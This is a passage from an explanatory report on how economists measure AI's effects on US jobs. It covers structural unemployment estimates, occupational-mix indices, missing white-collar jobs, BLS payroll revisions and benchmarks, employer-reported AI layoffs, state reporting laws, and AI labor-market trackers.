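Here *u* is the unemployment rate, *f* is the job-finding rate and *a* is the exponent on vacancies in the matching function. Dispersion is the standard deviation of job-finding chances across unemployed people. Like Lilien's σ, it is meant to rise when demand shifts between kinds of work. If *u* is 4 percent, *f* and *a* are both 0.3, and dispersion rises by 0.8 percentage points, structural unemployment rises by 0.14 points. If *a* is 0.5 instead, it rises by 0.09 points.

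To measure dispersion, they estimated how a person's chance of finding a job depended on AI exposure, AI adoption in the person's industry, age, sex, education and market tightness in the occupation. They measured AI adoption by the share of job postings in which employers asked for AI skills. Predicted chances became more dispersed after 2022, especially from 2024. When they removed the two AI variables from the predictions, dispersion hardly changed over the whole period.

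The 0.8-point rise in the dispersion of predicted job-finding chances is weaker evidence than it appears, because it does not directly measure the divergence in actual job-finding rates. Ahn and Carollo estimated one set of coefficients from data since 2023 and applied it to every year, so predicted chances can spread out only if the workers' characteristics do. An occupation's exposure score is fixed, but AI adoption rose sharply in 2024 and 2025, and the equation generally predicts lower chances where adoption is higher. Much of the measured increase therefore probably reflects the growing number of advertisements that mention AI. Actual job-finding rates did still diverge, as the unemployment figures suggest.

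The other method divides workers into four groups, by whether exposure and adoption are above or below average. For each group, a statistical model splits the monthly separation and job-finding rates into a trend, a cycle and noise. Ahn and Carollo then put only the trends into the steady-state formula:

natural rate = trend *s* / (trend *s* + trend *f*)

Workers with high AI exposure in high-adoption industries, about a quarter of the labor force, added 0.12 points to the national natural rate of unemployment. Other highly exposed workers added 0.05 points, so only about 0.17 points of the increase is connected to AI exposure. Workers with low exposure and low adoption added another 0.05 points, which the economists think may be due to immigration or supply shocks.

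The model separates trend from cycle by assuming that cycles last about three years. By May 2026, when the data end, job finding among the most affected workers had been weak for about three and a half years, so the model would tend to attribute part of the slump to the trend even if weak demand were the only cause. Real-time estimates of the natural rate are also generally imprecise. The confidence interval that Staiger, Stock and Watson calculated for 1990 was 13 times as wide as this 0.2-point rise.

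The agreement between the two methods adds little confidence because both rely on the same survey and exposure scores. Ahn and Carollo reasonably describe the result as a risk that the natural rate has risen.

The economists also saw a partial recovery in the first half of 2026, when job finding, job switching and market tightness all improved for highly exposed workers in high-adoption industries. They suggest that employers may have become less uncertain about the economy and what AI can do. By September, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reported growing evidence that the wider labor market recovery had regained momentum after a pause.

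AI became more capable and more widely used during 2026, so steady displacement should have worsened these workers' prospects. The recovery is more consistent with a temporary hiring freeze. If the recovery continues, the same model will probably attribute more of the earlier decline to the cycle, and the estimated rise in the natural rate will shrink.

### Has the mix of occupations changed faster?

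If AI were eliminating large numbers of jobs, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tested this with an occupational dissimilarity index. In its standard form, the index is

*D* = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *pᵢ*₀|

where *pᵢ*₀ is occupation *i*'s share of employment at the start and *pᵢ* is its share later. The example below uses invented numbers.

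| Occupation | Share in November 2022 (percent) | Share later (percent) | Difference, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Software developers | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Nurses | 30 | 33 | 3 |
| Drivers | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The differences add up to 8. The formula halves this sum because it counts each shift in share twice, once in the occupation that loses it and once in the occupation that gains it. The index is therefore 4 percent, which means that 4 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

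The Budget Lab's results, published in October 2025, covered the 33 months from ChatGPT's release to about August 2025. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* reported that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster than in similar periods after computers and the internet arrived, and that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had stayed steady, and AI exposure had not increased among unemployed people. Ahn and Carollo did find a shift toward exposed workers among some groups of job losers, but their data run nine months longer.

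The result is good evidence that AI had not caused mass displacement by the summer of 2025. It can't rule out smaller losses, and the researchers acknowledged that they might miss "a small fire starting on the stove". If AI eliminated a tenth of the jobs in Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group, which makes up 4 percent of the labor force, and everyone affected found work in other occupations, the harm to those workers would be severe, but the index would be at most 0.4 points higher. Sampling error can also hide a change this small. The formula ignores whether each change is positive or negative, so random errors in hundreds of occupations add up instead of canceling out.

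The index also misses changes within an occupation. If a company replaces two junior developers with two senior ones, the number of developers stays the same and the index does not move. It also does not move if a clerk stops entering invoices and starts checking what the software entered.

The household survey asks people who have kept the same employer whether their duties have changed since the previous month. Ahn and Carollo found that such changes were about equally common at all levels of exposure to AI until 2024, but then increased faster among the most exposed workers. They interpret this as firms reorganizing tasks around AI. Firms that stopped hiring may also have divided departing employees' work among those who remained.

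### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

The largest recent estimate of jobs lost to weak hiring comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 path. The report describes the difference as mostly people whom employers never hired.

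White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for about half of the shortfall, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have added since April 2023 if white-collar employment had followed its trend.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the slope of the line, because the projection covers almost seven years and small errors in annual growth accumulate. If underlying white-collar employment growth had been a quarter of a percentage point a year slower after 2019, the shortfall would be about 0.9 million. At half a point slower, it would be about 0.4 million, and at about 0.7 points slower, it would disappear.

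Slower growth is reasonable to expect because the labor force has almost stopped growing, which limits how many people any sector can add. Some office work was also already moving abroad or to ordinary software. The number of missing jobs also depends on the years chosen for the trend line. A line starting in 2010, at the bottom of a deep slump, would probably be steeper and produce a larger number.

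A straight line also does not account for the pandemic hiring boom, and according to the report, the end of that boom and higher interest rates may explain part of the gap. The report also finds that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. This makes AI a more plausible contributor, but it does not show how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs are due to AI.

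### Four assumptions about a world without AI

Each of these estimates depends on a counterfactual, an assumption about what would have happened without AI. The table applies the four methods to two invented cases. In one, AI reduces hiring by the same proportion in every occupation. In the other, AI has no effect, but high interest rates reduce hiring for four years, mainly in exposed occupations.

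| Method | Assumption about a world without AI | AI reduces all hiring equally | Interest rates reduce exposed hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borovičková and Macaluso | Exposed workers' exit rates move with everyone else's | Aggregate weakness | Structural change due to AI |
| Ahn and Carollo's trend model | Each group's natural rate stays at its December 2022 level | Higher natural rate in every group | Higher natural rate in exposed groups |
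| Budget Lab | The mix changes about as fast as after earlier technologies | No change | Somewhat faster change |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | White-collar jobs follow their 2005–2019 path | Missing jobs | Missing jobs |

None of the methods would correctly identify the cause in both cases. Comparing more and less exposed workers in the same month, as Borovičková and Macaluso do, removes the effect of a slump that hits everyone equally and doesn't require a forecast of how the economy would have grown. Their counterfactual is therefore more credible than one extrapolated from the 2005 to 2019 trend. But it works only if AI doesn't affect the less exposed workers and the two groups would have fared about equally well without AI.

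The estimates also measure different things, so 1.5 million missing jobs and a 340,000 rise in structural unemployment do not contradict each other. Someone who would have become an accountant but works as a nurse adds to the first number but not the second.

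## Data revisions and what they do to early findings

An estimate of AI's effect on jobs can change because the job counts behind it change. BLS revises each month's payroll figure at least three times, and researchers revise their results when they add data or improve their methods. An economist who relies on the first version of a number may be relying on an error that revisions will correct within a year.

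### How BLS builds a payroll figure

BLS starts with the employers that answered its survey in both the current month and the previous one, as Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, explains. It applies their growth rate to the previous month's total, industry by industry, and adds an estimate for firms that have opened or closed:

jobs this month = jobs last month × (1 + growth at responding employers) + net jobs from openings and closures

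Suppose an industry had 10,000 jobs last month. The responding employers grew from 2,000 jobs to 2,010, or by 0.5 percent, and BLS estimates that new and closed firms added a net 20 jobs. BLS then puts the industry at 10,070 jobs. Each month's total starts from the one before, so small errors add up over the year.

The first estimate of job growth changes partly because many employers answer the survey late. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) reports that 60.4 percent of participating employers answered in time for the first estimate in 2024, 89 percent in time for the second and 90.9 percent in time for the third. Researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) have found no consistent pattern in which private employers are late, but government employers often are. In the summer of 2025, the BLS's *Employment Situation Summary* (2025)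 lowered estimated job growth for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000. Nearly half of the combined cut of 258,000 came from government, mostly schools, so the revision was poor evidence of automation in offices.

BLS also recalculates its seasonal factors every month. These remove regular patterns such as holiday hiring, and each new month of data changes the estimate of those patterns. Decker calculates that new seasonal factors accounted for about two-thirds of the monthly revisions from 2021 to 2024, but for less than a tenth in 2025, when late and corrected reports mattered more.

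New and closed firms are harder to measure. A new firm cannot enter the sample until at least a year after its first hire, and a firm that has closed looks the same as one that has not replied. BLS fills most of this gap with a forecast based on about five years of tax records. In 2025 the forecast accounted for more than 70 percent of published private job growth. It can miss a turning point because it extends past patterns. If new firms use AI to start with fewer employees than earlier ones did, the forecast will also overstate hiring until the tax records arrive. Since January 2026 BLS has adjusted the forecast each month using current survey responses. This adjustment reduced errors in earlier trials but may amplify monthly noise.

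### September and October 2026 in successive reports

Gould's *A weakening labor market* splits the 78,000 jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) removed on December 4 into 57,000 for September and 21,000 for October. Together with the figures BLS published on November 6, this split gives each month's revision history.

| Change in payrolls (thousands) | October report | November 6 report | December 4 report |
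|---|---|---|---|
| August | +133 | +186 | +186 |
| September | +29 | +60 | +3 |
| October | | +165 | +144 |
| November | | | −6 |
| Average of the latest three months | | +137 | +47 |

September's figure doubled in the first revision and dropped to nearly zero in the second. Few additional employers report between the second and third estimates, so most of the second change probably came from corrected reports or new seasonal factors. Neither change was unusual. Since 2003, the first and third estimates have differed by an average of 51,000 jobs in either direction.

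In early November the three-month average was well above the highest breakeven estimate, the Kansas City Fed's 77,000, but a month later it had fallen below that estimate. Revisions explain only 26,000 of the 90,000 drop. The other 64,000 came from replacing August's strong figure with November's weak one. Without the revisions the average would have been 73,000, so the labor market would have looked roughly balanced even by the highest estimate.

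### The yearly benchmark

Each February BLS replaces its survey estimate for the previous March with a nearly complete count, about 97 percent of which comes from unemployment insurance tax records. It then adjusts the estimates for the months between that March and the one before, assuming that the error built up at a steady rate. Bernal and Khan describe this method in *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks*.

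This assumption can mislead anyone trying to date a structural break. Suppose 240,000 jobs disappeared in November and the survey missed all of them. The benchmark would subtract 20,000 jobs from the change in every month from April to March. A sudden loss in November would look like a gradual one that began seven months earlier. The tax records have a separate count for each month, so they are better for dating a break.

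The table shows the three latest benchmark revisions. The totals come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark* and *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026). The industry figures are final for 2024 and preliminary for the other two years. The 2025 industry figures come from the Bureau's *National Current Employment Statistics March 2025 Preliminary Benchmark Revisions* (2025).

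| Revision to March employment (thousands) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, preliminary | −818 | −911 | −79 |
| Total, final | −598 | −861 | Due February 2027 |
| Information | −63 (−2.1%) | −67 (−2.3%) | +87 (+3.0%) |
| Professional and business services | −380 (−1.7%) | −158 (−0.7%) | −76 (−0.3%) |
| Financial activities | −76 (−0.8%) | −39 (−0.4%) | +85 (+0.9%) |

An error of 861,000 over 12 months is about 72,000 a month, which is less than the standard error of a one-month change (74,000), so nobody could have noticed the problem in any single report. The update also lowered total job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, Reuters (2026) reported.

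The preliminary benchmark revision is useful because it comes about six months before the final one, but it was too low in every year from 2019 to 2025, by an average of 94,000 jobs. If that pattern continues, the final revision for March 2026 will be close to zero.

The three industry groups in the table include much of the office work that AI could do. For March 2024, BLS had overstated their employment by 519,000 jobs, or 1.5 percent. Economists looking for early effects of ChatGPT in the payroll survey were therefore using figures that were too high. But the revisions do not show that AI was responsible. For March 2025, these industries accounted for only 29 percent of the preliminary downward revision, while trade and transportation, leisure and hospitality, and manufacturing accounted for more than half. For March 2026, their combined revision was upward.

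### Revisions compared with the effects of AI

To judge whether a change in an industry is larger than the errors in its data, an economist can calculate the usual revision from past benchmarks:

*r* = √(sum of squared revisions / number of years)

The results below use the benchmarks for 2014 to 2024 in Bernal and Khan's article. If past revisions are a good guide, about 95 percent of future ones should be smaller than 2*r*.

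| Industry | Usual revision, *r* (percent) | Years with a downward revision, out of 11 | 2*r* in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 2.0 | 4 | About 110,000 |
| Professional and business services | 0.9 | 9 | About 400,000 |
| Financial activities | 0.6 | 5 | About 100,000 |

The effects economists are looking for are often smaller than these revisions. In the ADP data, employment in the most exposed occupations grew about 2 percentage points less than total employment over three and a half years. In the information industry, a single year's benchmark revision can change the employment estimate by that much.

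A decline among young workers is even easier to miss. Suppose people in their early twenties are 8 percent of an industry's workforce and their employment falls by 12 percent, as Tucker found in the most exposed industries. If nobody else is affected, total employment in the industry falls by about 1 percent, which is half the usual revision in the information sector. The payroll survey does not record age, so it cannot isolate this group.

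The data are good enough to detect much larger losses. Meng and Chen considered an extreme case in which employers had turned every hour that AI saves into a job cut. Total employment would then be about 2 percent, or 3 million jobs, lower. No benchmark revision since 1979 has exceeded 0.7 percent of total employment.

BLS revised its estimates for professional and business services down in nine of the 11 years, and the average revision across all 11 was half a percentage point downward. Because the revisions were usually in the same direction, an economist could reasonably subtract half a point from the latest estimate before looking for an effect of AI, although the pattern may not last.

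Revisions also vary with the business cycle. Decker measured revisions from the first to the third monthly estimate of private employment. They averaged 0.065 percent of employment in 2007–2009 and 0.028 percent in 2015–2019, or about 88,000 and 38,000 jobs if private employment is 135 million. An economist who set a warning threshold using the 2015–2019 revisions would have been overconfident in a recession, when telling displacement from weak demand matters most. Revisions from 2020 to 2025 were as large as in 2007–2009, partly because of the pandemic.

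Past revisions do not always predict the size of later ones. For total employment, the benchmark revisions from 2014 to 2024 implied a 95 percent range of about 590,000 jobs in either direction, but the revision for March 2025 was 861,000. One reason may be that the share of selected employers who provide data fell from about 58 percent before 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. Decker found that the forecast for new and closed firms caused only 14 percent of the 2025 revision, compared with an average of 82 percent in the large revisions of 2009, 2010 and 2012, so the sample itself had apparently become less accurate.

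### Vacancies and household data

BLS revises JOLTS a month after the first estimate and again each year. It scales the results to payroll employment, so errors in the payroll estimates carry over to JOLTS. If a benchmark revision lowers employment in professional services by 1.7 percent, estimated vacancies there fall by about as much, so the vacancy rate hardly changes.

A more serious problem with JOLTS is that only about a third of sampled employers have responded in recent years. No tax record counts vacancies, so BLS cannot check the survey against a complete total. If employers who have stopped hiring are more or less likely to respond than others, the resulting error could shift the measured Beveridge curve and remain in the data permanently.

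The household survey has no benchmark for unemployment either. Each January BLS introduces new population controls, the totals it uses to scale the survey up to the whole country, and it does not normally revise earlier months to match. Suppose the new controls add a million people to the population and 59 percent of them have jobs. Reported employment then rises by 590,000 between December and January, even if nobody was hired. Rates are much safer to compare between those two months than head counts, unless the new controls change the population's age mix or immigrant share.

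Because of the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, BLS did not collect household data for October, so no one can calculate how unemployment changed over the year to October 2026. Studies of job finding lose more, because they follow the same people from one month to the next and now lack two transitions, from September to October and from October to November. An economist can interpolate the unemployment rate, but cannot reconstruct which individuals found work. Low response adds to the uncertainty. Winter storms lowered the survey's response rate to 64.3 percent in January 2026, according to Wichita Liberty's *January 2026 Jobs Report* (2026).

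Payroll data exist for October 2025 because employers could report later from their records, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics has revised them. It first put the month's job losses at 105,000, then at 173,000, and at 140,000 after the benchmark revision.

Population estimates also affect the American Community Survey. Its new weights for 2024 roughly halved the gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs. Researchers can guard against this by publishing results with and without the weights and by comparing shares of an age group instead of numbers of workers.

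### False breaks from new codes

Statistical agencies sometimes move groups of jobs from one industry category to another. In the 2024 benchmark, about 50,000 jobs moved from computer manufacturing to corporate offices, which count as professional and business services. In 2018 a similar reclassification moved about 336,000 jobs out of one branch of wholesale trade. BLS recalculated the earlier years in both cases, so its current series have no jump. But someone who joined an old download to a new one would see thousands of jobs disappear from one industry and appear in another.

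Tax records can contain such errors too. In the 2025 benchmark, BLS excluded about 83,200 jobs in taxi and limousine services that appeared in the records.

Occupation codes cause more trouble for research on AI, because exposure scores depend on them. The household survey adopted new codes in January 2020. Economists connect the old and new codes with a crosswalk, a table that assigns each old occupation to one or more new ones. Suppose an old code covered 1,000 computer support workers, all counted as highly exposed, and the new codes split them into 600 help-desk workers with high exposure and 400 network technicians with low exposure. The exposed group shrinks by 40 percent, even though everyone still has the same job.

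A break caused by new occupation codes usually happens in a single month and affects workers of all ages, while a hiring freeze lowers employment gradually and affects young workers first. Comparing age groups within an occupation therefore removes part of the error, but not all of it if beginners are concentrated in one of the new categories. It is better to classify the same sample of workers under both systems and measure the difference. Where that is impossible, economists can merge categories until the old and new codes cover the same jobs, though this loses some detail.

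### How the Canaries estimate has changed

Researchers also revise their findings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have published three headline figures for the relative decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations.

| Measure | Data to July 2025 | Data to September 2025 | Data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression that removes shocks to each firm | 13 percent | 16 percent | No longer the headline |
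| Shortfall relative to less exposed occupations | 15 percent | | 19 percent |

On the newer measure, the gap grew by 4 percentage points in 11 months. The 2025 figure of 13 percent and the 2026 figure of 19 percent differ by 6 points, but 2 of those points come from the change of measure.

Some of the 4 points could also come from changes in the data. The economists improved the crosswalk that links ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and began filling in missing job titles. The sample includes only firms present throughout the period, so extending it by 11 months also removes firms that closed or left ADP during those months. That can change the estimates for earlier months, much as a benchmark revision does.

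The within-firm estimate changed more than the headline figure. It was the source of the original 13 and 16 percent figures but is now about 7 percent for the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it is more sensitive to the data improvements than the simple comparison is. The simple comparison, though more stable, does less to rule out other explanations.

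Researchers can show how much of each change in their findings came from new evidence by running the old method on the new data and the new method on the old data. They can do this only if they keep every version of their code and data. Private payroll companies rarely let outsiders see old extracts, so readers usually depend on the researchers to report the comparison.

### Replaying an indicator on the data of the time

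An indicator can look excellent when tested on today's figures because those figures include corrections made after the decision was due. A fair test uses the figures available on each past date. Archives make this possible for official data. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Summary table B. Establishment data, seasonally adjusted* (2025) still shows the original gain of 147,000 for June 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that BLS also publishes earlier estimates by industry back to 2003, and the St. Louis Fed keeps past vintages in an archive called ALFRED.

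A simple rule could signal possible displacement when employment in the information industry is at least 2 percent lower than a year earlier. Employment fell by 2.9 percent in the year to March 2025, from 2,940,000 to 2,856,000, so the rule gives a signal on today's data.

An economist using the rule in the spring of 2025 would have seen no signal. The preliminary benchmark later lowered the March figure by 67,000, so the survey's original estimate must have been about 2,923,000, only 0.6 percent below the year before. The correction appeared in September 2025 and entered the official series in February 2026, so the rule would have detected the decline five to ten months later than a test on today's data suggests.

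The next year had the opposite problem, with early estimates that were too low. The preliminary benchmark for March 2026 raised information employment by 87,000, or 3.0 percent, which implies a corrected total of at least 2.84 million, allowing for rounding. Employment had therefore fallen by less than 1 percent since March 2025, if it had fallen at all, so any signal from the rule that spring would have been false.

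The rule's threshold, a 2 percent decline, is no larger than the usual revision. If true employment were unchanged, revision errors alone would trigger the rule about 16 percent of the time. Raising the threshold to 4 percent, or two usual revisions, would cut that risk to about 2.5 percent. But it would also miss the real decline of 2.9 percent, so no threshold makes this series a reliable early signal of losses that small.

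Two years are too few to judge a rule, so a test should repeat the exercise for many industries and include at least one recession. It should also use the exposure scores and occupation codes available at the time, since a score from 2026 reflects what AI turned out to do. Even then, past revisions may overstate or understate future ones, because BLS changed its forecast for new and closed firms in January 2026.

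A benchmark revision already includes the survey's sampling error, so an economist widening the interval around a payroll figure should use the usual revision, *r*, in place of the standard error and not add the two. For a research estimate whose usual revision comes only from changes in data and methods, the combined error is √(*s*² + *r*²), where *s* is the estimate's statistical standard error. If *s* is 3 percentage points and *r* is 4, the combined error is 5. An estimated decline of 8 percent would then no longer be statistically significant, though it would be if the economist ignored revisions.

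### Which sources arrive early and which ones last

| Source | When the first figure appears | What changes later |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Within days | Removal of duplicates and the list of websites |
| Private payroll data | Within weeks | The sample of firms, job titles and occupation codes |
| Payroll survey | Usually within about a week of the month's end | Two monthly revisions, then the benchmark |
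| Household survey | Usually the same day as the payroll survey | Seasonal factors and, each January, population controls |
| JOLTS | About a month after the payroll survey | One monthly revision, then yearly ones |
| Unemployment insurance tax records | About six months after the quarter ends | Up to four revisions, usually small |
| American Community Survey | September of the following year | Weights, when population estimates change |

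The tax records are the best source for settling whether an exposed industry lost jobs, but they arrive too late for a first warning and don't include age or occupation unless researchers link them to other records. Job postings and private payroll data arrive early and have the detail needed for research on AI, but their revision histories are short and mostly unpublished. Economists should trust these early sources more for the direction of a large change than for its size.

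The payroll survey's monthly figures are useful for total employment, where benchmark revisions have averaged 0.2 percent over the past decade, but much less useful for a small industry such as information. BLS publishes the size of its past errors, so users can allow for them.

The unemployment rate is published quickly and barely changes afterward, but Decker warns against concluding that it is more reliable than payrolls. The household survey behind it also has errors, and BLS has no complete count of unemployed people to correct them against.

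## Combining indicators into a warning system

Neither job postings nor payroll records show why a job disappeared, so lawmakers have begun asking employers for their reasons and researchers have begun tracking several data series together.

### Employers' stated reasons

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. According to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28 percent of the month's total, up from 1,265 in October. They cited it for 142,393 cuts from January through November 2026 and for 214,218 since 2023. The 2026 count equals less than 0.1 percent of US payroll jobs.

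The monthly figures jump because one large company can dominate them. Cincinnati-based Procter & Gamble said in November that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, citing AI among its reasons. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 15,790 announced cuts in Ohio that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, so this one plan may account for most of the jump in cuts linked to AI. Many of the planned cuts will not happen for years, and some may never happen.

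Employers have reasons to exaggerate or hide the role of AI. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, especially if it also sells AI. Other employers may keep quiet to avoid angering their staff or attracting regulators. Some cuts, like those of the invoice clerks described earlier, have two causes, but Challenger's categories add up as if each cut had only one.

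Since 2025, the layoff notices that large employers must file with New York State have included a question about AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that a year later no notice had cited AI, although New York employers announced 19,756 job cuts in November 2025 alone. The employment attorney Michael Goldfarb told Giella that the state needs clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory. Employers across the country were publicly attributing tens of thousands of cuts to AI, so the count of zero is better evidence that the question is faulty than that nobody in New York lost a job to AI.

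In its voluntary Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks about their business, including whether they use AI. In a supplement from December 2023 to February 2024, it also asked firms using AI how this had affected their headcount. Kathryn Bonney and colleagues reported in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024) that many of these firms used AI for tasks their workers had done, but few had reduced employment because of it. Only about 5 percent of firms used AI at the time, so the answers are a poor guide to 2026.

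None of these sources records a hire that never happened. If a growing firm buys software instead of hiring ten more clerks, it has no cuts to announce, no layoff notice to file and no reduction in headcount to report to the Census Bureau.

### Laws and bills on reporting

Several states have passed or are considering broader reporting rules, and Congress has a bill before it.

| Measure | What employers report | Status |
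|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether layoffs are related to AI | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | In mass layoffs, the jobs and tasks that AI or other automation is replacing | Signed September 30, 2026, but not yet in force |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | AI's effects on hiring and business practices, once a year | Passed both houses in June 2026; awaiting the governor's signature in late August |
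| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (US Congress) | Layoffs related to AI | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026 |

The bill in Congress would also cover federal agencies, and the Department of Labor would publish the results. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

California's enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), is the most detailed. It applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must list the occupations and locations of the affected jobs, the functions it will automate and the type of technology. The state will publish a summary every quarter. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, although the text doesn't include one and most California laws take effect on January 1.

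California defines a mass layoff as one that affects at least 50 employees within 30 days, at a site that has employed 75 or more people in the past year. A firm that replaced six invoice clerks would have nothing to report. "Substantial part" also requires judgment, so two employers could describe identical layoffs differently. The number of reported AI layoffs in California will rise from zero when the law takes effect, even if employers don't change how they use AI.

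Earlier versions of the bill would have covered some missing hires. They would have required employers to notify the state of a "technological cessation in hiring", with penalties of up to $500 a day for failing to do so, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The state must instead report to them on AI and hiring by January 2028, and may recommend such a notice then. The law defines a cessation as permanently ending all hiring for an occupation or position. An employer that cut its yearly intake of junior programmers from 100 to 20 would not meet that definition, although it would account for 80 missing hires a year.

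New York's AI Labor Information Act would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report yearly on how AI affects their hiring, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). These reports would reveal more than waiting for a mass layoff, but employers would still have to estimate how many people they would have hired without AI.

### California's unemployment claims tracker

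The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) sorts new unemployment insurance claims by the AI exposure of the person's last occupation, without relying on employers' explanations. The lab, a University of California research center, publishes it monthly with the state's employment department. One version uses the 2023 exposure scores and the other uses observed use of Claude. Both count the highest-scoring quarter as highly exposed.

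In October 2026 the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 1.3 percent on the first measure, to 49,800, and by 2.0 percent on the second, to 64,500. Both changes were within the range of recent fluctuations. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) introduced the tracker in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* and found no statewide surge in AI-related layoffs through May 2026. But claims had risen since ChatGPT's release among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, and had risen sharply in exposed occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area. They were also high in the information and professional services industries.

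AI could explain this pattern, but so could a slump among technology companies that hired too many people during the pandemic. The tracker does not identify a cause, and the lab calls it a descriptive signal. Hyman told Route Fifty that the findings were "not a call for any particular policy response" (*California has started to track AI-related job loss*, 2026).

The tracker is weakest for young workers, who often do not qualify for benefits. Its charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are too small and noisy. Whether claims appear to rise or fall can also depend on how the data are presented. In the lab's figures for September 2026, seasonally adjusted claims from exposed occupations rose modestly, while the unadjusted three-month averages fell by 4.4 and 9.1 percent.

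### Stanford's dashboards

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) project tracks employment, signs of economic transformation and AI adoption in three separate dashboards. Its Canaries Dashboard updates the ADP payroll research of Brynjolfsson and colleagues every month. The dashboard still shows employment declining among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

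The dashboard uses firms with five years of continuous payroll records. The five-year window moves forward each month, so some firms leave the sample and others join with each update. By the end of 2027 the window will no longer include November 2022, so the lab will have to change its method if it wants to keep measuring employment from ChatGPT's release. It already plans to expand and reweight the sample.

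The Transformation Tracker combines 12 national indicators. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The lab defines transformation as explosive growth in which capital can replace labor well enough to drive growth by itself, a much more extreme outcome than displacement in some occupations. An indicator can also be rated strong without a recent change. Capital's share of income is rated strong because it keeps rising, but it started rising long before generative AI.

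The third part, the Adoption Monitor, collects surveys of AI use. Reported use has generally grown, but some recent surveys show that use at work has fallen. Tracking adoption alongside employment is useful because AI is a less plausible cause of job losses in an industry that hardly uses it.

### Why a rising index may not mean more AI

A warning system often reduces its data to a single number, such as a share or an index, which can rise for more than one reason. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, a paper from October. Their main example is an index from OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site, that compares the growth of hiring for AI skills with the growth of all hiring:

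index = change in ln *A* − change in ln *B*

Here *A* is the number of people hired with AI skills and *B* is the number of all hires. OECD.AI publishes the index but neither count. Suppose employers keep hiring 100 AI specialists a month while a recession cuts total monthly hires from 10,000 to 9,000. The index rises by about 10.5 percent, although AI hiring hasn't changed. Employment also weakens, so an economist comparing it with the index could conclude that AI was displacing workers.

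Bertamini and colleagues showed that the estimated link between the index and employment adds together three quantities:

estimated link = effect of AI hiring + difference in cyclical sensitivity + shocks that affect both

An economist cannot separate them using only the index and employment data, even after controlling for country and year. Publishing the two counts would remove the second term but not the third. Higher interest rates, for example, could reduce both AI hiring and total employment without either causing the other.

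In data for 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024, employment growth was about 0.47 percentage points lower when the index was one standard deviation higher. Even under the most favorable assumptions, the method would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect were at least 0.70 points. In a second sample, running to 2025, the link disappeared once the researchers left out 2021, when Eurostat redesigned its labor force survey. In at least 81 of 208 cases, the index was positive in one download and negative in another.

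Challenger's figures have the same problem, but the firm publishes both counts, so readers can see why the share rose. AI's share of announced cuts rose from 4.7 percent in the first 11 months of 2025 to 20.6 percent in the same months of 2026, more than a fourfold increase. The number of cuts employers attributed to AI rose only 2.6-fold. The rest of the increase came from a 41 percent fall in total cuts. If the total had not changed, AI's share would have been about 12 percent.

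The paper is about ratios, but an average of many indicators can mislead in a similar way. If rising AI adoption and falling employment both raise an index, a recession could push it up even if adoption hasn't changed. Publishing each component would let users check whether this had happened.

### False alarms across many indicators

Suppose a labor department follows 20 independent indicators and tests each at the 5 percent level. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false signal is

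1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. Repeating the tests every month raises it further. California's tracker reports claims for 14 regions, and testing those alone would give a 51 percent chance of a false signal if they were independent.

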